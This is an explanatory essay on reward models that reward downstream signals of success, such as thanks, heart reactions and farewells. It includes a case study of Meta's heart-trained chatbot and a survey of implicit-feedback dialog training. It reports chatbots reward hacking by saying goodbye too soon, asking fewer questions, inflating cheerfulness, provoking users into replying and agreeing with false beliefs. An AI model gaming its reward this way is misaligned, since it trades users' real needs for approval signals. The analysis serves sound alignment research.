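# Reward models that score the effects of good outcomes instead of their causes

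## Why a good predictor of approval can be a bad goal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a numerical score. Developers fit it to records of human judgement, so that outputs people approve of score high and outputs they dislike score low. They then train a second system, called the policy and usually a chatbot, to produce outputs with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better.

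This procedure uses the score first to predict approval and then as the goal of policy training. When developers fit the reward model, it can predict approval from anything that tends to accompany a good answer, including things that happen because the answer was good, such as a user's thanks or a friendly goodbye. During policy training, the policy can often produce the thanks or the goodbye without the good answer. Such a sign is called a downstream signal, which tends to occur because the outcome was good but does not make the outcome good when produced. A reward model has a reversed dependency if it relies on a downstream signal as if producing it would bring about the good outcome. Reversed dependencies are one source of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without delivering the benefit the designers wanted.

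### Fitting the reward model

The usual data are pairwise comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, and that mark is the label the reward model has to predict. To get from marks to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

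P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two points, 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the standard construction. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the following quantity small on average over the comparisons:

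loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below. The loss has no term for the rater's reasons. If friendly closings appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and nothing else the reward model reads accounts for the difference, then scoring friendly closings higher lowers the loss, whether or not they make an answer better.

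Chat products record users' reactions to single messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a chatbot's message. The model estimates the probability p of a heart directly, since there is no pair of messages to compare. Its loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p when the user gave a heart and −log(1 − p) when they did not.

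*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that the choice between the two forms matters less than it seems, because policy training needs only a score that ranks answers in the right order, and ordinary yes-or-no classifiers can provide one. That seems right, but it also means that neither form protects against a reversed dependency. A ranking can be correct for the answers in the data and still be wrong for the answers a policy later writes to raise its score.

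### Training the policy against the score

In policy training, the policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. The standard objective is

average score − β × KL(policy, reference).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. A larger β penalizes this movement more heavily. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. Lambert also derives the exact solution, a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β).

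Suppose a closing phrase appears in one answer in a thousand before training and adds one point to the score regardless of what else the answer contains. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^10, about 22,000, and the phrase ends up in 96% of answers. Doubling β reduces that to 13%. The penalty slows the policy's movement towards everything that scores well, whether or not the points reflect a better answer.

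In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as you optimise a policy harder against a reward model. Human labels are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised policies against the small ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It had an effect like stopping early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

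Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it was trained on. An over-optimised policy does get better at its task, but that task is not quite the one its designers intended.

Such a curve does not by itself indicate a reversed dependency. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target into four classes. Only one of them, causal Goodhart, depends on which thing causes which. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to a different class, in which the policy drifts towards answers unlike any the reward model was fitted on. The causal class is distinct because the measure can fail even on answers like those it was fitted on.

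### How a feature comes to go with a good outcome

The outcome is the real benefit the designers want, such as solving the user's problem. A feature is anything one could measure about the conversation. When a feature and a good outcome tend to occur together, they are usually related in one of three ways.

The feature may cause the outcome (feature → outcome). For example, the correct command in an answer fixes the user's computer. A policy that produces more of this feature does more good, and a reward model should score it highly.

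Or a common cause, called a confounder, may influence both the feature and the outcome (feature ← common cause → outcome). Answer length is the standard example. Gao and colleagues suppose that informativeness makes an answer both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and a policy trained on its score produces longer answers of the same quality.

Or the outcome may cause the feature, as when the user says thank you because the computer works again. This case can lead to the reversed dependency.

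Real features rarely fit just one of these arrangements. Length is partly a cause of a good answer and partly only a correlate, since padding adds nothing but an answer too short to hold the necessary steps fails. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a similar point about programs that classify text. In film reviews, the word "Titanic" may correlate with praise because search engines return positive reviews of famous films, but replacing it with another title leaves the review just as favourable. The word "not" also correlates with the verdict, but removing it can reverse the meaning. The paper describes features by two probabilities: necessity, the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and sufficiency, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A user's thanks is neither necessary nor sufficient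 for a good outcome, because deleting it from the transcript wouldn't stop the computer working and adding it to a failed conversation wouldn't repair the computer.

The direction of causation is easy to overlook in text data because it can run either way. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) contrast two uses of reviews. When a program predicts how many readers will vote a product review "helpful", the votes are a response to the text. When a program predicts a film review's star rating, the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. Both data sets pair text with numbers, but a correction that suits one causal direction can fail in the other. They add that an association can also arise from selection. If a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then genre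 and rating are associated in the data solely because of the cut-off.

Work on reward models usually makes a coarser distinction. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides an answer's attributes into those that determine the true reward and "spurious" ones that do not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes much the same division and attributes reward hacking to a direct path from non-causal factors, such as length, to the predicted reward. Both divisions group features that share a cause with the outcome together with signals downstream of it. This is reasonable for the policy's output, since adding either kind of feature doesn't improve the outcome. But the two differ in how well they predict it. A shared cause is only one contributor to the outcome, whereas a downstream signal reflects the whole outcome, including the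 effects of causes that nobody recorded. A downstream signal can therefore be the most accurate predictor available, which makes it harder to give up.

### Seeing a signal and setting it

Statisticians distinguish between observing a feature that arises by itself and setting it deliberately, which they write as do(feature). The chance of success given thanks, P(success | thanks), and the chance of success when someone has arranged for thanks, P(success | do(thanks)), are different quantities.

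Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations and half of them succeed. Users give thanks after 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures, which is 300 successes and 50 failures. So 86% of the conversations with thanks succeeded. Of the 650 without thanks, 200 succeeded, or 31%. Now suppose a reward model sees only whether the user gave thanks, and is trained on a record of which conversations succeeded. It learns to score conversations with thanks at 86% and those without at 31%, which correctly predicts how often each group succeeds.

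Suppose the policy now finds a way to get thanks from every user, perhaps by asking for it, while its help stays the same. All 1,000 conversations contain thanks, but still only 500 succeed. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.86, while the success rate stays at 50%. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, in which someone fixes a variable on the path from the goal to the measure. This can raise the measure, and it cuts the measure's link with the goal. They point out that causal failures of this kind can happen without any uncertainty or misunderstanding of the original relationship. Thanks is still useful for filtering past conversations, since 86% of those with thanks in the old logs succeeded, but it fails as a target for new ones. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same criticism formally. It says that the reward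 model has learned how its estimate varies with surface features, whereas policy training needed P(Y | do(D)), the effect of giving response D on the true preference Y.

One might hope that a reward model which also sees the real causes of success would rely on those and leave the thanks alone. A second example, with quantities in place of yes and no, shows that it would not. Let

G = X + e and S = G + u.

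G is the outcome, and X is the part of it that the reward model can assess from the answer, such as the quality of the explanation. The term e is everything else that determines whether the user gets helped, such as an odd setting on the user's machine. S is the downstream signal, and u is noise in it, such as the user's mood. We assume that e and u are normally distributed with mean zero, and that they are independent of each other and of X.

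The reward model sees X and S and has to predict G. It knows X already, so what remains is to guess e. Subtracting X from S leaves e + u, and the best guess of e is a fixed share of that remainder:

w = var(e) / (var(e) + var(u)).

The best prediction of G is therefore X + w(S − X), or (1 − w)X + wS. S gets the weight w even though it isn't in the equation that produces G, so setting S to any value would leave G at X + e. If var(u) and var(e) are equal, w is 0.5. If var(u) is a tenth of var(e), w is 0.91, and X, the only visible variable that affects the outcome, gets a weight of 0.09.

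More data of the same kind does not help, because even an infinite sample would yield exactly the weight w. A cleaner signal makes the problem worse, because w approaches 1 as the noise shrinks. The usual test of a reward model also makes it worse. Developers measure held-out accuracy, which is how well the model predicts labels on data from the same source that were not used to fit it. A model that ignores S has an average squared error of var(e), and one that uses S has (1 − w) times that, which is half as much in the first case and 9% as much in the second. Choosing between the two on held-out accuracy therefore favors the model with the reversed dependency, and the margin grows as the signal gets cleaner.

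The policy's behavior depends on how much effort each way of raising the score takes. If it improves X by one unit, G rises by one, S rises with it, and the score goes up by one. If it raises only S by one unit, the score goes up by w and G doesn't change. Real improvement still raises the score more per unit, so a reversed dependency does harm when the signal is easier to produce than the outcome. At a weight of 0.91, faking the signal is the better strategy if it takes less than 91% of the effort of real improvement. A chatbot can easily meet that threshold when the signal is a polite phrase, which takes almost no effort to add.

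The same fraction appears in a milder setting, where Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. The expected quality of a high-scoring output depends on the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. Because quality contributes to each output's score, choosing an output with a higher score raises expected quality, though by less than the score rises. When a policy sets the signal directly, the fraction measures only how misleading the score will be.

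Ordinary correlation between features is also a different problem, though held-out tests fail to reveal it in the same way. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used answers graded for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the first grade plus three quarters of the second. They fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to training sets in which the correlation between the two grades ranged from 0 to 0.9. As the training correlation rose, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new data with the same correlation, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the correlation was negative. Both features contribute to the reward in this experiment, and unlimited data could in principle separate their effects, whereas in the example with G and S, a model fitted to unlimited data would still learn the wrong weight.

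### The outcome and the label

In both examples, the reward model had access to the outcome. In practice it has only a label, the recorded preference or reaction, which can be affected by things other than the outcome. For example, someone who knows the answer tends to sound confident, so tone and correctness share a cause, but making a wrong answer sound more confident does not correct it. However, the rater reads the tone before giving a verdict, and it may well sway that verdict. If it does, tone is a cause of the label but not of the outcome. Lambert says the typical products of over-optimisation include confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

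The question "does this feature cause what the reward model predicts?" is therefore ambiguous. It could be about people's approval or about the quality that approval is meant to indicate, and confusing the two can undermine careful causal work. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that the associations between texts and preferences in a data set are causal effects under certain assumptions, chiefly that nothing hidden influences both the texts people see and the preferences they express, and that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring. The first assumption fails easily. For example, medical experts ask technical questions and so receive answers full of jargon, but they also like jargon more than other people do. Even when every assumption holds, the theorem is only about what causes preferences. A perfectly randomised experiment on tone could show that confidence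 wins approval, and a reward model that relied on confidence would then predict the labels correctly but be useless for judging whether an answer is true.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own experiments. They measured how a reward model diverges from the labels, but their set-up could not capture any divergence between the labels and what people intend, because it defined the gold score as the truth. As an example of such divergence, they cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball.

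A downstream signal can enter this process through the conversation the reward model reads, the label it predicts, or the wording of the reply it scores, and the heart-emoji model of Han and colleagues is exposed to all three. Its input includes up to ten turns of earlier conversation, which may contain a user's "thanks, that worked." This is less dangerous when training treats the conversation so far as fixed, because every candidate reply then follows the same thanks. It becomes dangerous when the policy's earlier messages can influence what the user says later and the policy gets credit for it. The label is also a downstream signal, because users give hearts after the fact, so even a reward model that predicted hearts perfectly could be predicting only a signal. Finally, the reply can contain wording that usually accompanies success. A warm farewell tends to come at the end of a conversation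 that has gone well, but the policy writes the farewell itself, whereas the thanks and the heart come from the user. Meta's chatbot, trained partly on the heart score, began closing its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

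## The Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye in an experiment that used the reactions of ordinary users alongside the judgement of trained annotators. Han and colleagues worried that the annotators' written guidelines capture what researchers want from a chatbot better than what its users want. Users of the chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold on a message to attach a heart. The team built a reward model called P[Love] to predict these hearts and made its score one of the goals of policy training.

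### Why hearts, and what the reward model learned from them

The team compared hearts with thumbs up and thumbs down. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to learn from, easy to read as praise or complaint, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. In a regression that controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, a first-day heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. Thumbs up were associated with 5% higher odds and thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

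The obvious explanation is that people who like the chatbot both give hearts and come back. If so, giving hearts doesn't cause users to return, and a chatbot that got more hearts through some trick would not keep more users. The regression can't rule this out, so the choice of target already rested on an association.

Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10% of a training set of one million examples. Each example contains a reply, the conversation before it, and whether the reply got a heart. P[Love] reached an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations, meaning it scored a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85% of the time.

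The team read the messages that had drawn hearts and found encouragement, replies that closed a conversation on a good note, and factual answers that users seemed to believe were correct. P[Love] gave its highest scores to emotional and empathetic replies, often farewells. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, because it had learned only the patterns that show in the wording, and whether an answer is true does not. The team concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for tone and style.

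P[Love] predicted changes in the heart rate very well. The team took ten earlier candidate versions of the chatbot, averaged each one's P[Love] score over the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the averages with the change in heart rate when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still a strong correlation. But nobody had trained any of the ten to raise the score, so any farewells they produced were incidental. The result supports using P[Love] to veto a release that would lower the heart rate, one of the uses the team proposed, but it is much weaker evidence that P[Love] would make a good training goal.

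### Three policies with different weights

The team then trained three policies from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model, fitted to annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to a safety reward model. The policies differed only in the weight on P[Love]. For each prompt, the policy wrote several answers, and training moved it towards the one that scored best, with a KL penalty. The team randomly assigned each user to a policy and tested each policy on at least a million prompts.

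| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per message, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate policy and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive policy means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with 52% against the moderate policy. Both policies trained on P[Love] also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

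In one published example, a user greets the chatbot partway through a conversation. The baseline returns the greeting and asks whether the user wants help or just a chat. The reply with the higher P[Love] score also says hello, but then tells the user that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive policy says goodbye each time, once adding "You're welcome". When the user types "ok", it says goodbye again. The team saw this repetition mostly when the prompt was unclear or contained no real instruction.

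### How a farewell came to predict a heart

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to replace the eggs in a cake and gets an answer that works. The user says thanks and goodbye, the chatbot wishes them a lovely day, and the user puts a heart on that last message. The log shows a heart on the farewell, although the useful message came earlier. Han and colleagues found that users generally give hearts to close a conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message.

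In this story, the good answer leads to both the farewell and the heart, so P[Love] rewarded the chatbot for producing an effect of success. Part of the association may also arise because people tend to react when they are leaving, so that the end of a conversation prompts both farewells and hearts, however well it went. Either way, saying goodbye earlier doesn't give the user the working recipe or make them ready to leave.

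The missing follow-up questions fit the same explanation. A question at the end of a message invites a reply, so that message is less likely to be the last one, which is where users tend to leave hearts. In another example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline asks what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply omits the question, says tough times are temporary and lists resources.

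Another Meta team found the same pattern with a different user reaction, the thumbs up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common, and the team called this "ending bias". Users also often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Reward models fitted to these reactions then scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

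P[Love] had the earlier conversation as input, so in principle it could have learned that users welcome a farewell only when they are leaving. Fewer than one in a hundred of the baseline's messages contained "bye", and presumably most of those farewells were appropriate. If the logs were similar, they contained very few misplaced farewells, so P[Love] probably had little chance to learn that users don't reward them.

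### How much of the rise "bye" can explain

The published figures allow a rough upper limit. Assume that the link between "bye" and hearts is wholly causal, so that adding the word to any message doubles its chance of a heart. Set the baseline's average heart rate at 1. Messages with "bye" then have a rate of 2, and since they make up 0.72% of the total, the rest must have a rate of 0.993. The aggressive policy says "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, which gives

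0.028 × 2 + 0.972 × 0.993 ≈ 1.021.

So the extra farewells account for about 2 points of the 28% rise. For the moderate policy, the same calculation gives 1.3 of the 9.7 points. If the team measured the factor of two in the training set, where hearts were oversampled, the factor in live traffic would be about 2.25, and the 2 points would become 2.6. The real contribution is probably smaller than any of these estimates, because saying goodbye to someone who has just typed gibberish is unlikely to double the chance of a heart.

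Some farewells, such as "take care" and "have a wonderful day", don't contain the word "bye", so farewells as a group may explain more than 2 points of the rise. Most of it must still come from something else, most likely the warmer tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new replies as more positive, and the team noticed more cheerfulness and more exclamation marks, while average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be a large part of what users want. If so, tone causes hearts by pleasing users, and rewarding it involves no reversed dependency.

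A chatbot that pleases users can also make more errors, which hearts don't measure. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models to respond more warmly and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than in the originals. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users wrote that they were sad. The researchers trained for warmth directly, so their figures may not apply to Meta's chatbot. But a reward model that can hardly distinguish true replies from false ones would do little to prevent a similar loss of accuracy.

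The heart rate may also have risen because conversations got shorter. It is hearts divided by messages, so it rises if conversations lose messages that seldom get hearts. Suppose each conversation has ten messages and one conversation in a hundred earns a single heart, which is a rate of 0.1% per message. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight messages and the same users still give their hearts, the rate becomes 0.125%, a 25% increase with no additional hearts. A chatbot that says goodbye more and asks fewer questions could well shorten conversations, and hearts per user would be a better way to check. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) analyses the general problem. Users choose their next request in response to the last reply, so a model can improve its average in a live test by changing which requests it receives, even if it handles each kind of request no better.

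### What the live test can and cannot establish

Because the team assigned users at random, the test shows that switching to the aggressive policy raised the rate of heart reactions during the test. But the policies differed in tone and questions as well as farewells. To isolate the effect of farewells, the team would have to randomise the closing phrase and keep the rest of the reply fixed.

The evidence for the moderate policy is also weaker than it looks. The published interval for its increase runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial. But some people give hearts freely and others never do, so a million prompts from a smaller number of users carry less information than a million independent ones. Li adds that each reply influences the user's next prompt, which can make averages noisier still. If the standard error were 8% larger than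 the published one, the moderate result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The aggressive result would remain significant until the standard error was about three times the published one.

The test also didn't measure whether users were better off. Han and colleagues warn that the hacking may trade long-term engagement for short-term approval. Judging by their retention figures, the extra hearts probably made little difference to whether users stayed. If the heart ratio in the regression is the share of a user's messages with a heart, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%, even on the generous assumption that hearts cause retention.

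The prediction of hearts did hold up. The average P[Love] score rose by 18% for the moderate policy and 33% for the aggressive one, and live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since P[Love] was fitted to oversampled data, but the order is right and the sizes are not far off. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the score kept climbing while the gold score fell, but here hearts rose along with the score. Hearts were only weakly linked to the benefit to users, so building stronger reward models for user reactions, as the team suggests, can solve only part of the problem. A more accurate P[Love] might learn that goodbyes to gibberish earn no hearts, but it would still reward anything that earns hearts without helping users.

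### When a user's thanks becomes exploitable

P[Love]'s input also included the user's messages, and thanks in those messages could raise the score. Meta's training held the earlier conversation fixed, so all the candidate replies to a prompt got the same bonus and the policy could not increase it by replying differently.

The thanks could still make P[Love] look better than it was. AUROC compares messages from different conversations, so a reward model can score well by recognising happy users without judging replies at all. Nie and colleagues report that their models of user reactions relied too heavily on the mood of earlier turns. Han and colleagues knew it might be unclear which turn had earned a reaction, and ran a test on a public data set of annotators' comparisons. They kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single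 answers. It was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on full pairs. But choosing at random made good and bad labels equally likely for every prompt, so the earlier conversation carried no information about the label, whereas in real chat logs it carries a great deal. The correlation of 0.95 is better evidence on this point, since all ten versions answered the same prompts.

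Training over whole conversations removes the protection. If thanks in the history adds half a point to each later score, then drawing out thanks early raises the policy's total score. The policy can do this by solving the problem, or by asking "Did that help?" and steering the user towards easy requests.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of change in small, simpler tests where a learner could improve its later results by altering its own future inputs. Learners given ordinary training on the present step mostly did not do this. When the researchers added an outer loop that compared several learners over time and copied the more successful ones, the learners often began to do it, even though the performance measure had not changed. A company that trains on single replies but picks its releases by live tests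 has a similar outer loop. Choosing among a handful of releases is much weaker selection than their algorithm applied, so the danger is probably small, but fixed conversation histories do not remove it entirely.

### Lower weights and a helpfulness constraint

The team dealt with the farewells by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one, for which they report no visible reward hacking. However, the moderate policy still says "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asks half as many questions. It gets 35% of the aggressive policy's gain in hearts but 62% of its increase in "bye". The team themselves call the example of the greeting answered with a farewell "reward-hacky", and it comes from a comparison of the baseline with the moderate policy. A lower weight weakens the incentive for everything P[Love] rewards, without separating a tone that users enjoy from a farewell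 that comes too soon.

For future work, they suggest using helpfulness as a constraint by maximising P[Love] only among replies that the helpfulness reward model scores highly. They expect that model to give a high score to one "bye" when the user is ready to leave and a low score to a string of them. This would improve on the original setup, in which each reward model had its own set of prompts. Replies to P[Love] prompts apparently faced no helpfulness check, so helpfulness influenced them only through training on other prompts. The change would not require a new framework, because the team already used a variant of the one that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues developed at Meta in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) describes that framework as designed for adding constraints on a model's outputs.

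Related work on programming tasks is encouraging. *ReCode* (2025) combines a reward for code that runs correctly with a learned score for the quality of the reasoning behind it. Simply adding the two led the policy to inflate the reasoning score without writing better code, so the method counts that score only when the code works. But running a program checks the outcome directly, whereas a helpfulness reward model is another learned predictor of approval, with its own weaknesses.

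*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one version of the constraint, which holds average scores to a threshold and gets more weight while the policy violates it. Farewells that appear in 2.8% of messages would barely change an average. A check on each reply would be stricter, but it can't use one threshold for all prompts, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between answers to the same prompt. A score of 1.5 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when they used low average scores to find difficult prompts and found that long conversations routinely scored low. A workable rule would require each reply to score at least as high on helpfulness as the baseline's reply to the same prompt.

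Even then, a policy could answer the question properly and add "Bye! Sending love!" at the end. The reply would pass the check, and P[Love] would still score it higher than the same answer without the farewell. The constraint usefully limits how much help the policy can give up for hearts, but it does not remove the reversed dependency.

Nie and colleagues were more cautious about user reactions. They tried five signals, including hearts, and judged reward models of this kind unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. They kept two, which predict whether the user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and used them only as additional scores when choosing which sampled replies to train on. One reason was that a reward model scored their twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet their measure of how deeply users engaged fell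 by 2.9%. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Their caution is sensible, but their method differs from the earlier experiment only in degree, since Han and colleagues also trained their policies by sampling four replies and keeping the best.

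## Training on what users say or do next

What users say or do after a reply provides far more data than heart ratings. They may laugh, complain, rephrase their question, copy the answer into a document or leave. Researchers call this implicit feedback, because users react without meaning to rate anything. It costs almost nothing to collect, and it comes from the people the system serves. But each of these reactions has causes other than the quality of the reply, and a policy can learn to influence those causes instead of improving its replies.

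### Chatbots rewarded for the user's mood

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and bot reply. They scored the conversations with a formula of seven terms, all weighted about equally. Five terms measured the user's behaviour: positive sentiment, a shift from negative to positive sentiment, the number of words typed, the length of the conversation, and laughter, which they detected by counting "ha". The other two rewarded the bot for staying close in meaning to the user's message and for asking questions.

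The reward for asking questions failed first. It gave a bot half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark. Without a KL penalty, the policy asked a question every turn and filled each message to the maximum length with near-gibberish. Policies with the penalty kept to plausible English but became more polite, cheerful and supportive. The bot rewarded only for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful. The team had not rewarded politeness, so they began measuring the change by counting the bots' use of phrases such as "thanks" and "have a great day".

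In one published exchange from the follow-up study, a user opens by asking what's up, and the bot replies that it hopes they have a great day and wishes them the best. The user thanks it and calls it sweet. The bot's reply is much like the misplaced farewell from Meta's chatbot, but this user responds warmly. The user is responding to the good wishes, since the bot has not yet done anything else.

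In that larger follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) chose their signals more carefully. They computed 30 candidates and kept those that were higher for replies users had upvoted, which ruled out conversation length. They trained on about 45,000 pairs, and 80 new people then talked to the bots and rated them on seven-point scales. The table compares the original language model with the two best versions trained on the combined reward.

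| | Original model | KL-control Q | KL-control Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive user reactions (standardised) | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Rated quality | 2.65 | 2.23 | 1.98 |
| Rated diversity | 4.05 | 2.65 | 2.30 |
| Sum of five ratings | 16.03 | 12.18 | 11.30 |

Users reacted more positively to the trained bots but rated them lower. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have fallen because the bots repeated themselves, rather than because of the signal. They probably did so because limited data led the policies to settle on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. Diversity fell the most, which fits this explanation.

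Their comparison of bots trained on one reward each is more informative. The bot rewarded for its own cheerful tone drew the most positive user reactions of the eight (0.14) but the lowest quality rating (1.90). The bot rewarded for the user's sentiment scored 0.05 on reactions and 2.60 on quality, close to the original model. With 40 ratings per bot, the margins of error on quality overlap slightly, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, we would expect this pattern if people answer cheerfulness with cheerfulness whether or not they enjoy the conversation.

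Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several signals on a much larger set of logs, containing 3.1 million messages by Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's response from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. The classifiers predicted, for instance, whether the user would respond at all, write at least 20 words, or express joy. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidates and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and a language model labelled the behaviour in each reply.

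| Signal | Net win rate over baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User writes 5 words or more, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Pang and colleagues suspect that the bot provoked people into answering. A user may reply because the conversation is interesting or because the bot has said something outrageous, and a long reply may be a tirade. Requiring the user's reply to show joy rules out outraged replies, and the share of controversial bot messages halves. The percentages are all multiples of one half, which suggests about 200 bot messages per signal. If so, the rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% is only seven messages and could be chance, while the halving of controversial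 ones is less likely to be.

All these signals also made BlenderBot seek information more often, and a user can only send a next message if the conversation continues. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked fewer questions after training on hearts, which tend to come at the end of a conversation. In both cases the policy moved towards the point in a conversation where the signal occurs. BlenderBot shifted even though it was not retrained and choosing the best of 20 samples is a mild form of optimisation.

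### Complaints and praise in real chat logs

People who use a general assistant for work often say what was wrong with an answer, which is more specific than a laugh. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such remarks in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors compare chatbots. Following categories proposed by Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues, they treated praise as positive feedback and four other responses as negative: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer lacked.

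The researchers first hand-labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative, and praise was rare. They then prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label more conversations. When tested on the hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. A model trained on these labels therefore learns from an incomplete and rather inaccurate record of what users expressed.

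In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found that users were praising a model for going along with improper ones. Many of these requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model past its safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Such praise is weak evidence that the last answer was good, and training on it would reward the model for complying with improper requests.

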